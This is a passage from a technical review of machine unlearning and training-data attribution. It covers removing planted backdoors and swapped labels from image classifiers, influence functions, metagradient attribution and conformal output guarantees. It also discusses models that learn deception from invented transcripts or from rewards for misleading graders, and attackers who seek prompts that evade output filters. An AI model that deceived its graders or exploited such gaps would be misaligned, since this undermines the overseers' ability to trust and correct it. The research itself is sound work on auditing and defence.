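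They then gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 percent of the corrupted examples, in steps of 10, and averaged the results over three seeds. With 500 poisoned images, 1 percent of the training data, retraining without the identified images gave no improvement until the developer had found about 80 percent of them. So roughly 100 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for the new model to learn the backdoor. With swapped labels, the results of retraining improved steadily as the developer found more of them. Methods that continued training on the retain set also did poorly against the backdoor, since the retain set still contained poisoned images.

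One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when given only 10 percent of the poisoned images. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. However, it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another, and it did not reduce the confusion caused by the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that a few weights carry most of the backdoor, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. The measurements fit this explanation, since some weights were about 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the rest of the data, whereas for the swapped labels the ratio stayed below 200.

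Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer the gold standard when some of the corruption remains unknown. Triantafillou and colleagues read the same results as showing that methods for example deletion fail at concept deletion. The second reading seems better, because retraining without all the corrupted images (S*) still gave the best results in these experiments, and Goel and colleagues use the resulting model as their target. Retraining fails when it leaves out only the known corrupted images (S) but the aim is to remove the influence of all of them.

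In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) scored methods directly against that target. A score of 100 percent means the model classifies images with the patch as well as one retrained without any poison. The middle column gives the average over cases where the developer had found 10 to 100 percent of the poisoned images.

| Method | Poison healed, 10–100% found | Poison healed, one image found |
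|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.7% | 19.5% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | 18.2% |
| The new method in *Potion* | 93.7% | 68.0% |

The new method is a version of Selective Synaptic Dampening that lowers the model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average instead of 5.7. It could often remove most of the backdoor when given a single poisoned image. But when the patch appeared in a random corner of each image, no method could remove the backdoor given only one poisoned image.

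Success against backdoors also did not reliably predict success against other corruption. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) varied how much the corrupted examples had in common, from randomly wrong labels, through swapped classes, to a backdoor. A few leftover backdoor examples can teach a model their shared pattern, which it then applies to every image with the patch. A leftover image with a random wrong label mostly affects the model's answer for that image. Retraining on partly cleaned data therefore fails more suddenly when the corruption is more regular.

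Averaged over all three kinds and ten discovery rates, the retrained model correctly labeled 54 percent of the corrupted images, compared with 35 percent for the unmodified model. The method from *Potion* reached 49 percent but badly damaged the model's general accuracy. REM reached 81 percent. It adds neurons to the network, trains them so that the corruption collects there, and then removes them. An approximate method can therefore beat exact retraining by a wide margin in a test of concept deletion, which would make no sense if retraining on the retain set were the standard.

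All these experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers planted the corruption themselves, so they knew exactly what S* was. Goel and colleagues also assumed that the developer finds a random sample of the corrupted examples. This is reasonable if the developer audits a random part of the data. A developer who follows up complaints will probably find the most conspicuous cases, and a method might generalise less well from those.

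Sometimes developers no longer have the training data. For such cases, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use a small set of new examples with the suspected kind of corruption. They train the model briefly on these to make the corruption worse, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. The forget set needn't overlap with the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this may also be true of forget sets for large language models, since researchers often don't know what those models were trained on, and suggest that their definition could be broadened to allow it.

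### Which concept, and which examples?

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples do not determine a concept. In their illustration, two circles and a star could stand for "being a circle or a star", for all shapes, or for those three examples only. The algorithm gets the same forget set in each case, but the reference model differs. Someone has to specify which concept the examples stand for, a problem Yoon and colleagues raised about requests to forget Stephen King.

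Even if the concept is clear, finding the rest of its examples may be impossible. Goel and colleagues cite learning theory results suggesting that a small sample may not be enough to find them when the data have many dimensions and the corruption is hard to detect. Their images have 3,072 dimensions, and an attacker would want the poison to be hard to notice. This limits what any algorithm can achieve, but the reference would still exist.

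Some abilities may have no reference either. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the training data makes sense. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, which means finding the outlines of things in a picture. Almost any photograph helps to teach this, so S* would be most of the dataset, and a model trained on the rest would lack much more than edge detection.

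Deception could be like the backdoor or like edge detection, depending on how the model learned it. If researchers train a model on 500 invented conversations in which an assistant lies about its work, they can train a second model without those conversations and compare the two to see what habit the conversations added. The second model is as good a reference here as it is in the case of planted poison.

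Ordinary training text includes examples of deception in novels, court reports and advice on avoiding fraud. A model can also learn much of what lying requires from honest text, such as how to work out what another person does and doesn't know. Any rule about which documents count as examples of deception would be partly arbitrary, and a broad rule would remove so much that the retrained model would differ from the original in many ways unrelated to honesty.

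The behaviour might also come from rewards instead of documents. If training rewards a model for answers that merely look correct to a grader, the model could learn to mislead graders without reading any examples of misleading them. One could count the rewarded episodes as S*, but removing them would change the later episodes, so there is no fixed set of remaining data to retrain on.

The retrained model is probably not a usable standard for deception in this general sense. Even if someone specifies S*, concept deletion requires only that the unlearned model match one that never trained on those examples, so the unlearned model may still deceive people if the retrained one would.

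## The view that the useful question concerns the model already trained

Example deletion and concept deletion both use a fresh training run as their standard. A developer investigating a strange answer from a deployed model usually wants to know only which training examples led that particular model to give the answer, and what it would have said without them. Some researchers think attribution methods should answer these questions and be tested on how well they do so. Their view grew out of repeated attempts to find out what influence functions estimate.

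### Deriving the influence function

An example is either in the training data or not, but calculus requires a quantity that can change smoothly. The derivation therefore gives the example an adjustable weight w in the loss, where w = 1 counts the example in full and w = 0 removes it. The influence function is the rate at which the trained model changes as w moves away from 1.

For the three-point line, put the weight on (3,6) and use half the squared error as the loss, which keeps the derivatives tidy and leaves the best slope unchanged. The total loss is

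½(1 − b)² + ½(2 − 2b)² + w × ½(6 − 3b)².

At the best slope, its derivative with respect to b is zero:

−(1 − b) − 2(2 − 2b) − 3w(6 − 3b) = 0.

This must remain true as w changes, so b has to move with it. Differentiating with respect to w gives

(5 + 9w) × db/dw − 3(6 − 3b) = 0.

At w = 1, where b = 23/14, db/dw is (45/14)/14, or about 0.23. Removing the point lowers w from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the slope is −0.23. The true change is −0.64.

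The 45/14 is the size of the gradient of the point's own loss, or how hard the point pulls on the slope. The 14 is the curvature of the total loss, or how strongly the data as a whole resist a change. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this calculation from statistics into modern machine learning. For a model with many weights, the pull becomes a vector g and the curvature becomes a matrix H of second derivatives, called the Hessian:

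predicted change in the weights after removal = H⁻¹g.

Multiplying this by the gradient of a measurement gives the predicted change in the measurement. For the squared error at the test point (4,4), the predicted change is −4.72, and the true change is −6.61.

The estimate is good for small changes in weight and gets worse as the weight approaches zero:

| Weight on (3,6) | Predicted change in slope | Actual change in slope |
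|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.023 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | −0.115 | −0.169 |
| 0 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

The error comes from treating the curvature as fixed at 14. The point (3,6) supplies 9 of that 14, so removing it leaves a curvature of 5 and makes the line much easier to shift. The remaining share, 5/14, is one minus the point's leverage. Dividing −45/196 by 5/14 gives the exact answer, −9/14.

A Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that it is exact for any least-squares problem, while influence functions often get the pattern of effects right but significantly underestimate their size. In their test on a film review classifier, the Newton step came much closer to full retraining than influence functions did, especially when they removed many reviews.

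People still use influence functions because they take less computation. One calculation with H covers every possible deletion, whereas the Newton step needs a new curvature for each set of removed examples. Influence estimates also add, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This is convenient, but the sum can be badly wrong. If (2,2) and (3,6) are both removed from the data for the line, their estimates nearly cancel and predict a slope change of −0.05, but the slope actually falls by 0.64.

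### Testing the estimate against retraining

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, a simple classifier that suits the theory because its loss has a single minimum. They trained it on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and picked a test image that it got wrong. They then found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the loss for that test image, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

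Koh and Liang then tried a small neural network with 2,616 weights, which had not fully converged after 500,000 updates. In such a network the curvature can be negative in some directions, so the formula no longer describes a minimum. To fix this, they added a constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. For the 100 most influential training images, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

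That result supports the retrained model as a target less than it appears to. Koh and Liang removed an image and continued training from the finished model for 30,000 updates, rather than starting again from random weights. They also described influence functions as measuring only local changes, and left open how to handle, for example, removing all of one hospital's patients from the data.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks and got much worse results. They measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining for the 40 training images estimated to influence a test image most. On MNIST, using the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the small network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. For a test image with a typical loss,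 ResNet-50's correlation was 0.19.

Ordinary training choices mattered too. On a tiny network for classifying irises, where Basu and colleagues could calculate the curvature exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. So crude approximation of the curvature can't be the whole explanation.

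On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but here Basu and colleagues also doubted retraining as the reference, because removing one of the 1.2 million training images may have almost no effect. When they trained the finished model for two more passes through all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, a change large enough that it could easily hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

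### An accurate answer to a different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified five sources of the disagreement.

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from random weights and continuing from the present ones. A network's loss has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the present weights.
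- The non-convergence gap arises because developers often stop training early. Further training then changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.
- Linearisation error comes from extending a straight line from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal, as in the table above.
- Solver error comes from approximating H⁻¹g, since nobody can invert the full matrix for a large network.

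The three-point line shows the non-convergence gap. After three updates from a slope of 0, its slope is 1.60, and the minimum is at 1.64. If someone deletes a point and resumes training, part of the change in slope occurs only because the original run had not converged. Bae and colleagues regard this part as a nuisance. To the extent that it explains the disagreement between influence functions and retraining, they think influence functions are arguably more useful.

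"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" solves each intermediate version of the problem and measures how far apart the resulting networks' outputs are. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement on every task, and for most networks the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The paper calls the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between two legitimate questions, while the other two are mistakes in the calculation.

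This led them to define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the present model and looks for the weights that minimise

(change in predictions on the training data) − (loss on the removed example) + (penalty for moving the weights).

A Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from the loss, measures the change in predictions. For the squared-error loss used here, it is half the squared difference between the new and present predictions. This term in effect replaces the training labels with the model's present predictions, so the present model counts as fully trained even if its developer stopped training early. Subtracting the removed example's loss cancels that example's influence on the model. The penalty keeps the weights close to their present values.

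The proximal response calculation is meant to hold the present model's predictions and weights in place while changing only the contribution of one example. It therefore concerns the present model, which is part of its definition. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds have different proximal responses, even though the distribution of retrained models is the same for both.

On the fully trained line, with no penalty, the proximal response is a slope of 1, the same as refitting. With a penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance from the present slope, it is 1.41, exactly the influence function's estimate. This penalty was chosen to make them agree, but it illustrates Bae and colleagues' remark that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". The estimate is far from the refitted slope but exactly matches the result of this more cautious adjustment.

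The next table gives their results for several networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each number is a rank correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under one of three references.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the present weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
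| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 training examples, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough. They also chose the examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang had tested the most influential ones. Basu and colleagues found that their correlations dropped sharply for less influential examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the contrast between the first and last columns is too large and too consistent to be due to sampling chance.

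The agreement between the influence estimates and the proximal response is a real finding, although it may seem circular because Bae and colleagues defined the target by working out what the method already estimates. They computed the proximal response separately, by training the network on the new objective, so the estimates could have failed to match it. The agreement doesn't show that the proximal response is worth estimating. For that, Bae and colleagues rely on uses such as finding mislabelled examples, where a developer needs a good list of candidates to check by hand.

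The proximal response would be a poor substitute for retraining when handling an erasure request. The line fitted with the penalty has a slope of 1.41, which retains almost two thirds of the deleted point's effect. A stronger penalty keeps the answer closer to the present model and so retains more of the deleted data's influence.

Later work on attribution has largely accepted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to explain what influence functions approximate in networks that have not converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on it to justify a standard calculation that combines damping with a non-negative version of the curvature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the original form's poor performance in practice.

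### Fixing the random choices

Ilyas and Engstrom also want to explain an individual model, but they keep actual retraining as the test. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that if training involves chance, no method can predict exactly what a new run without some example will produce. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of any prediction splits into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds.

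A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the same for every method. Suppose someone trains the line on (1,1) and (2,2) for three updates and tosses a coin to choose a starting slope of 0 or 2. The final slope is 0.58 or 1.42. The best single prediction is the average, 1.00, which is wrong by 0.42 every time.

Single-model attribution fixes the seed, and with it every random choice in training. The reference is the model that the same run would have produced without the example. A fixed seed gives one correct answer, so a method could in principle predict it perfectly.

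A removed example gets a weight of zero and keeps its slot in the batch. If the remaining examples moved up to fill the gap, the same seed would produce a different sequence of batches, and the comparison would mix the effect of the deletion with the effect of reordering.

### How MAGIC works

MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom propose, gives every training example a weight and treats the whole training run as a function f. Given a list of weights w, f returns a measurement on the model that results from training with them. The original run has all weights equal to 1. A first-order expansion around that point gives

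f(w) ≈ f(all ones) + the sum over examples of (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ.

Deleting a set of examples changes their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect is minus the sum of the derivatives with respect to those weights. This has the same form as the classical influence function, which assumes that training ended at a minimum and uses the curvature there to compute the derivatives. MAGIC instead differentiates through the updates that the run actually made, which gives the metagradient.

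The calculation runs backwards through training. It starts with the final model and computes how a small change in its parameters would affect the measurement. It then loads the model from before the last update, computes how the weight of each example in that batch affected the measurement through that update, and repeats this for each earlier update. Adding up an example's contributions from every step gives the derivative of the measurement with respect to that example's weight.

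Fitting the line takes only three updates, which move the slope from 0 to 1.15, then 1.495, then 1.60. Extra weight on (3,6) raises the slope at a rate of 0.9 in the first update, 0.383 in the second and 0.227 in the third. Each update also shrinks any earlier difference to 30 percent, so by the end the first rate has fallen to 0.081 and the second to 0.115. Adding these to the third rate gives 0.42, so the predicted effect of deleting the point is −0.42.

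From a starting slope of 2, the same calculation predicts −0.18. The true effects are −1.02 for the run that started from 0 and −0.23 for the run that started from 2. Both predictions are too small in magnitude, as one would expect when deleting a third of the data, but the metagradient correctly shows that the point mattered more in the run that started from 0. The classical formula, applied to the fully trained line, gives −0.23 for both runs.

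As training continues, the metagradient from either start also settles at 0.23. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show more generally that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiation through a long enough training run, even if the loss does not have a single minimum. This may help explain why influence functions are useful for networks that break the assumptions of the original derivation.

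A metagradient predicts well only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. If reducing an example's weight by 2 percent doesn't have roughly twice the effect of reducing it by 1 percent, a linear prediction will be inaccurate. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, but that researchers can often find a smooth variant. For language models, they added a small constant to the Adam update rule, which divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size, to keep the derivative from becoming extremely large.

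Another workaround is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point. The method then does not measure the effect of data used during those updates. Either way, a developer generally has to plan for this kind of attribution before training. If the deployed model came from a procedure that isn't smooth, accurate results for a smoother version of that procedure describe a different model.

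### How well it predicts

Ilyas and Engstrom evaluate MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, a researcher removes a random subset of the training data, say 1 percent, retrains, and records a measurement such as the loss on one test example. The researcher repeats this for many subsets and uses the attribution method to predict each result. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, usually averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

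Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 and still get the sizes wrong. If three deletions change the loss by −0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, predictions of −0.002, 0.001 and 0.003 score 1. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore also plotted predicted losses against actual ones. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, but those of two leading earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

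MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, when the subsets were a random 1 percent of the data. The earlier methods scored about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on roughly 300,000 instruction-following examples and predicted its loss on exam-style questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

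These comparisons favour MAGIC in one respect, because the test holds fixed the random details of a particular training run, which TRAK and EK-FAC were not designed to capture. Some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 may therefore arise because the older methods were built to answer a different question, though their near-zero scores on Gemma suggest that they would also score poorly on a test of average behaviour.

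MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom tested deletions of up to 20 percent and attribute the decline to curvature, the same problem that makes the influence function fail when (3,6) is removed entirely. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up mainly about computing many metagradients more efficiently, gives more detailed figures. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, exact metagradients scored an average of 0.91 over ten seeds for 1 percent deletions and 0.78 for 5 percent.

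When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories, however, the scores were 0.995 and 0.996, with no decline. Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write, and the run is short, so the outcome probably changes almost linearly with the data weights. The result is encouraging for questions about fine-tuning data, but it is much weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model learns most of what it knows and where nobody has run this test on a large language model.

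The effects of random deletions are also easier to predict than those of many deletions people care about. A random 1 percent of a dataset rarely contains everything on one subject, but the examples involved are similar to one another when someone asks to remove an author's books or a developer looks for the source of unwanted behaviour. If the dataset contains two copies of the mislabelled cat, the derivative for each may be small, so a first-order method wrongly predicts that removing both will change little.

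Theoretical results give similar reason for caution. For large removals in a logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the influence function's error grows roughly as k¹·⁵ when k examples are removed at random, but can grow as k² for the worst choice of examples. A high linear datamodeling score is good evidence about scattered deletions, but a developer who plans to remove a cluster of related documents should test the method on clusters.

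### What a developer learns from a fixed seed

Koh and Liang give an example of a question that suits this approach. They trained a classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the classifier misclassified many other children. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced one of the mistakes, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

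A developer with a faulty model wants to know what caused the fault in that particular model. For a neural network, averaging over hypothetical runs with other seeds could mislead the developer. If the seed actually used led the model to rely heavily on one bad document that would have been harmless under most other seeds, the average would understate that document's importance to the model in use.

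Fixing the seed is also compatible with the stricter definitions of unlearning. If a method could turn the model from each seed into the model that the same seed would have produced without the forget set, the unlearned models would have exactly the same distribution as the retrained ones. The single-model standard is even stricter than retrain equivalence, which doesn't require a match for each seed. MAGIC doesn't meet the single-model standard because it predicts measurements without changing the model's weights.

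An answer about the model already trained is less helpful to someone choosing data for the next run. That run will normally have a new seed, and perhaps a different architecture and much new data. In the line example, dropping (3,6) matters far less in a run that starts from 2 than in the one that starts from 0, and no one could tell this from the first result, however accurate it is.

Ilyas and Engstrom accept that some people care more about the training procedure than about one model, and suggest averaging the single-model answers over several seeds. The single-model answers can't be recovered from the average, because a method that predicts the average perfectly may still be wrong about every individual run. Averaging also requires training a model and computing a metagradient for each seed. It can hide the effect of an example that mainly makes runs more or less alike, which is why Mlodozeniec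 and colleagues would predict the whole distribution of outcomes.

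## The view that outputs should be judged without a retrained model

People who ask a developer to remove something from a model often care mainly about what the model will produce afterwards. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) compare two models. One was never trained on a person's data but might still reveal private information about them. The other was trained on the data, but its developer can certify that it doesn't reveal the information. They prefer the second, and want researchers to define unlearning by statistical guarantees on outputs, without using a retrained model as the reference.

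Proponents of judging outputs without a retrained model give three reasons. First, weights close to those of a retrained model don't ensure similar behaviour. Second, developers can fabricate training records, so even a perfect match proves little to a sceptical user. Third, a retrained model can still produce the unwanted output. For example, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs can draw Mickey Mouse. They regard the third problem as the most serious because neither better algorithms nor trusted auditors would fix it.

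### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" covers two different acts. Removal means ensuring that certain training examples have no effect on the weights, usually by retraining without them. Suppression means making unwanted outputs less likely, by training the model further or placing a filter around it.

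Different laws may require different actions. If someone objects that a company used their records without consent, removing the records may be the whole remedy, and filtering the model's outputs may not address the objection. But in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in Europe, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

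Removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are different acts, and neither achieves the other. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A user could type in the address and age of someone whose records the developer removed, and the model might infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people. A filter might block that answer, but filters often need the information they are meant to hide. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman, for example, has to recognise Spiderman. Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted kept off its platform so that it could identify copies.

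Copyright is harder still, because American courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and no formula settles that. A parody may be lawful where a plain copy isn't, and a filter generally can't tell how someone will use a picture. A developer might instead offer a retrained model as evidence. If it draws much the same picture without having trained on the artist's work, the developer could claim independent creation, a defence to infringement. Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, since other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data.

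They also point out that harmless outputs can have harmful uses. An explanation of an ordinary chemical reaction could be the step a would-be poisoner was missing. They conclude that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results, and suggest that the interested parties often really want suppression. Their argument supports the focus on outputs, but it also makes it doubtful that anyone can list in advance everything a model must not produce.

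### How a guarantee on outputs works

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay start with a grading function, which scores an output, and a threshold that the score must reach for the output to be admissible. Their definition has two conditions:

P(admissible output on a retained input) ≥ 1 − α

P(inadmissible output on an input to be forgotten) ≥ β.

The definition works if "admissible" means "correct", since the model should then be right about retained subjects and usually wrong about forgotten ones. It is also meant to work with graders that score privacy leaks or toxicity. But if a higher score means a safer output, the second condition would require unsafe outputs on the forgotten subjects. A guarantee against harm therefore needs a separate measure for each condition, which is easy to add but isn't in the definition.

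The main example uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's single answer into a list of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Suppose a developer sets aside a calibration set of 99 labelled pictures that the model never trained on. For each picture, the score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label, so a high score means a poor prediction. The developer takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the list for a new picture contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

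If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. There is therefore at least a 95 percent chance that the score is no higher than the threshold, and so that the list contains the true label:

P(true label is in the list) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.05.

This holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists. The 95 percent is an average over new pictures and calibration sets, so the rate could be much lower for one kind of picture.

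In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) want the model's lists of candidate labels for a forgotten category to leave out the true label. Retraining often doesn't achieve this. In an ImageNet experiment by Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, retraining reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 84 to 33 percent, but the lists still contained the true label more than 90 percent of the time. They call this "fake unlearning". A defender of retraining would say that the model had legitimately learned from other pictures how to narrow down the answer.

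This guarantee also limits how much a model can forget. If the calibration set mixes retained and forgotten categories, the lists may miss the true label at most 5 percent of the time overall. When forgotten categories make up 10 percent of the mix, the lists can therefore miss the true label for at most half of the forgotten examples. The method that Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay propose also generalised imperfectly. In one test, the lists missed the true label for 97 percent of the forgotten examples used for unlearning, but only 59 percent of unseen examples of the same kind.

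### Guarantees for generated text

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the number of attempts at an answer, because a language model can produce too many possible answers to list. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores how well it avoids the forbidden information. If the score is too low, the first model writes another answer using the verifier's comments, without any change to the weights.

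The calibration set here consists of prompts, and each prompt's score is the number of attempts needed to get an acceptable answer. With 99 prompts and α = 0.1, the developer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is four, the system stops after four attempts, and a new prompt of the same kind has at least a 90 percent chance of getting an acceptable answer by then. If none of the four answers is acceptable, the system returns the best one.

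The verifier's mistakes lower the guaranteed rate, from 90 to 85 percent if it wrongly accepts or rejects answers 5 percent of the time. Across ten pairings of models, the average score for avoiding forbidden information rose from 6.1 to 9.0 out of 10, with an average of 2.7 attempts. This is a substantial improvement for a method that needs no training, although another language model did the scoring.

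A developer can also test a finished system directly. Suppose 1,000 independent test prompts produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.003, so the developer can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent for prompts drawn in the same way. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay give a 1 percent limit on revealing private information as an example of a useful guarantee. Establishing that limit with the same confidence would take 299 tests without a failure, while a limit of one in a million would take about three million.

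A user can understand such a figure without knowing anything about training, and it applies to the model actually in use. Neither is true of ε and δ, which describe a distribution over training runs.

### Close weights and close distributions

Is closeness to a retrained model really so uninformative about outputs? Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay illustrate their case with a model that has two weights, a and b, and multiplies them by its input:

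output = a × b × x.

Suppose the retrained model has a = 1,000 and b = 1, and the unlearned model has a = 1,000 and b = 1.01. The weights differ by only 0.01, but for x = 1 the outputs are 1,000 and 1,010, and a larger a would widen the gap. Large differences in weights can also be harmless, since a model with a = 1 and b = 1,000 gives the same outputs as the retrained model.

Real networks can be just as sensitive to small changes in their weights. In one image classifier, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay flipped the signs of about half the weights in the first layer. This changed the full weight vector by only 1.6 percent of its length, but accuracy fell by 82 percentage points, to almost zero. A paper that reports only a small distance between weights therefore shows very little about how the unlearned model behaves.

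The (ε, δ) definition compares how likely retraining and unlearning are to produce particular models, not how far apart the models' weights are. If retraining always gives b = 1 and unlearning always gives b = 1.01, the weights are close, but the two procedures fail the definition for any δ below 1 because anyone who sees b knows which procedure produced it.

When two distributions of models are close, the distributions of their outputs must be close too. The definition applies to every set of models, including the set that output a certain phone number when prompted. If ε and δ are small, unlearned models can therefore output the number only about as often as retrained models do. The same is true of any other test of the outputs, including tests that nobody has devised yet.

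Weight distance can be a step towards such a guarantee. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the method first finds an upper limit Δ on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. It then adds random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of at least

(Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

With Δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise level is about 0.1. In the product model, this noise spreads the outputs by about 100 in either direction. If the retrained model gets the same noise, the difference between 1,000 and 1,010 is hidden. The noise also makes the model much less accurate, so sensitivity to small changes in the weights remains a practical problem for certified methods.

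Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay also compare heat maps showing which parts of a picture influenced two classifiers, one retrained and one unlearned with a certified method. The maps look clearly different, but one map from each classifier can't refute a claim about distributions. The certified method, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), limits the size of the weights and then continues training on the retain set with added noise. Plain retraining is probably the wrong comparison for it, because its guarantee mainly uses a reference model that has been through the same noisy process after retraining.

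Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay accept that ε and δ limit the differences in behaviour, but object that nobody can check those differences in practice without a retrained model. Auditors can at least catch some false claims. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained a model with a random half of the candidate batches of data, unlearned those batches, and tried to guess from the resulting model which ones it had trained on. If the guesses are right too often, ε must be larger than a value that can be calculated. For methods with proofs, these lower bounds were very small and consistent with the claims. For methods without proofs, they often exceeded 50 or 60, and a guarantee that weak rules out practically nothing. However, the audit needs many training runs, so it still requires the heavy computation that Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay complain about.

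The (ε, δ) guarantee is still open to the criticism that it is only relative to retraining. If half of all retrained models would reveal the phone number, about half of the unlearned ones may do so too. Someone who wants the number kept secret needs an absolute limit on the chance of revealing it, and closeness to a retrained model provides one only if the retrained model is already known to be safe.

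### Prompts chosen by an attacker

The output guarantee has a comparable weakness, since it holds only for prompts like those used in calibration or testing. Assuming that future prompts will be similar is reasonable for a customer service system whose users ask much the same questions each month. But someone determined to misuse a model looks for unusual prompts that work, and can reuse any that do. A patient person may also succeed with ordinary prompts. If the failure rate is 0.3 percent, trying 1,000 independent prompts gives about a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

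Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay acknowledge the problem, but think that versions of conformal prediction that allow for changes in the data can handle it. Those methods may work well when users' habits drift, but they seem less promising against an attacker, who can choose prompts the developer didn't anticipate. Including known attacks in the calibration set would help only against attacks that resemble them.

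The guarantee also applies only to the system that the developer tested. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that their method can't protect against an attacker with direct access to the model, who can run it without the verifier. Changing the weights avoids that problem, but a test of outputs still doesn't show whether a little further training would bring the information back. Relearning tests are used to check this. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which even quantization, a routine way of storing weights with fewer digits, recovered supposedly forgotten information.

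### Two guarantees for two purposes

Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient if the developer only needs to control outputs. They object to treating it as evidence that the training data no longer has any influence. In their example, a model certified never to reproduce the unauthorised reasoning traces could still have the skill it learned from them.

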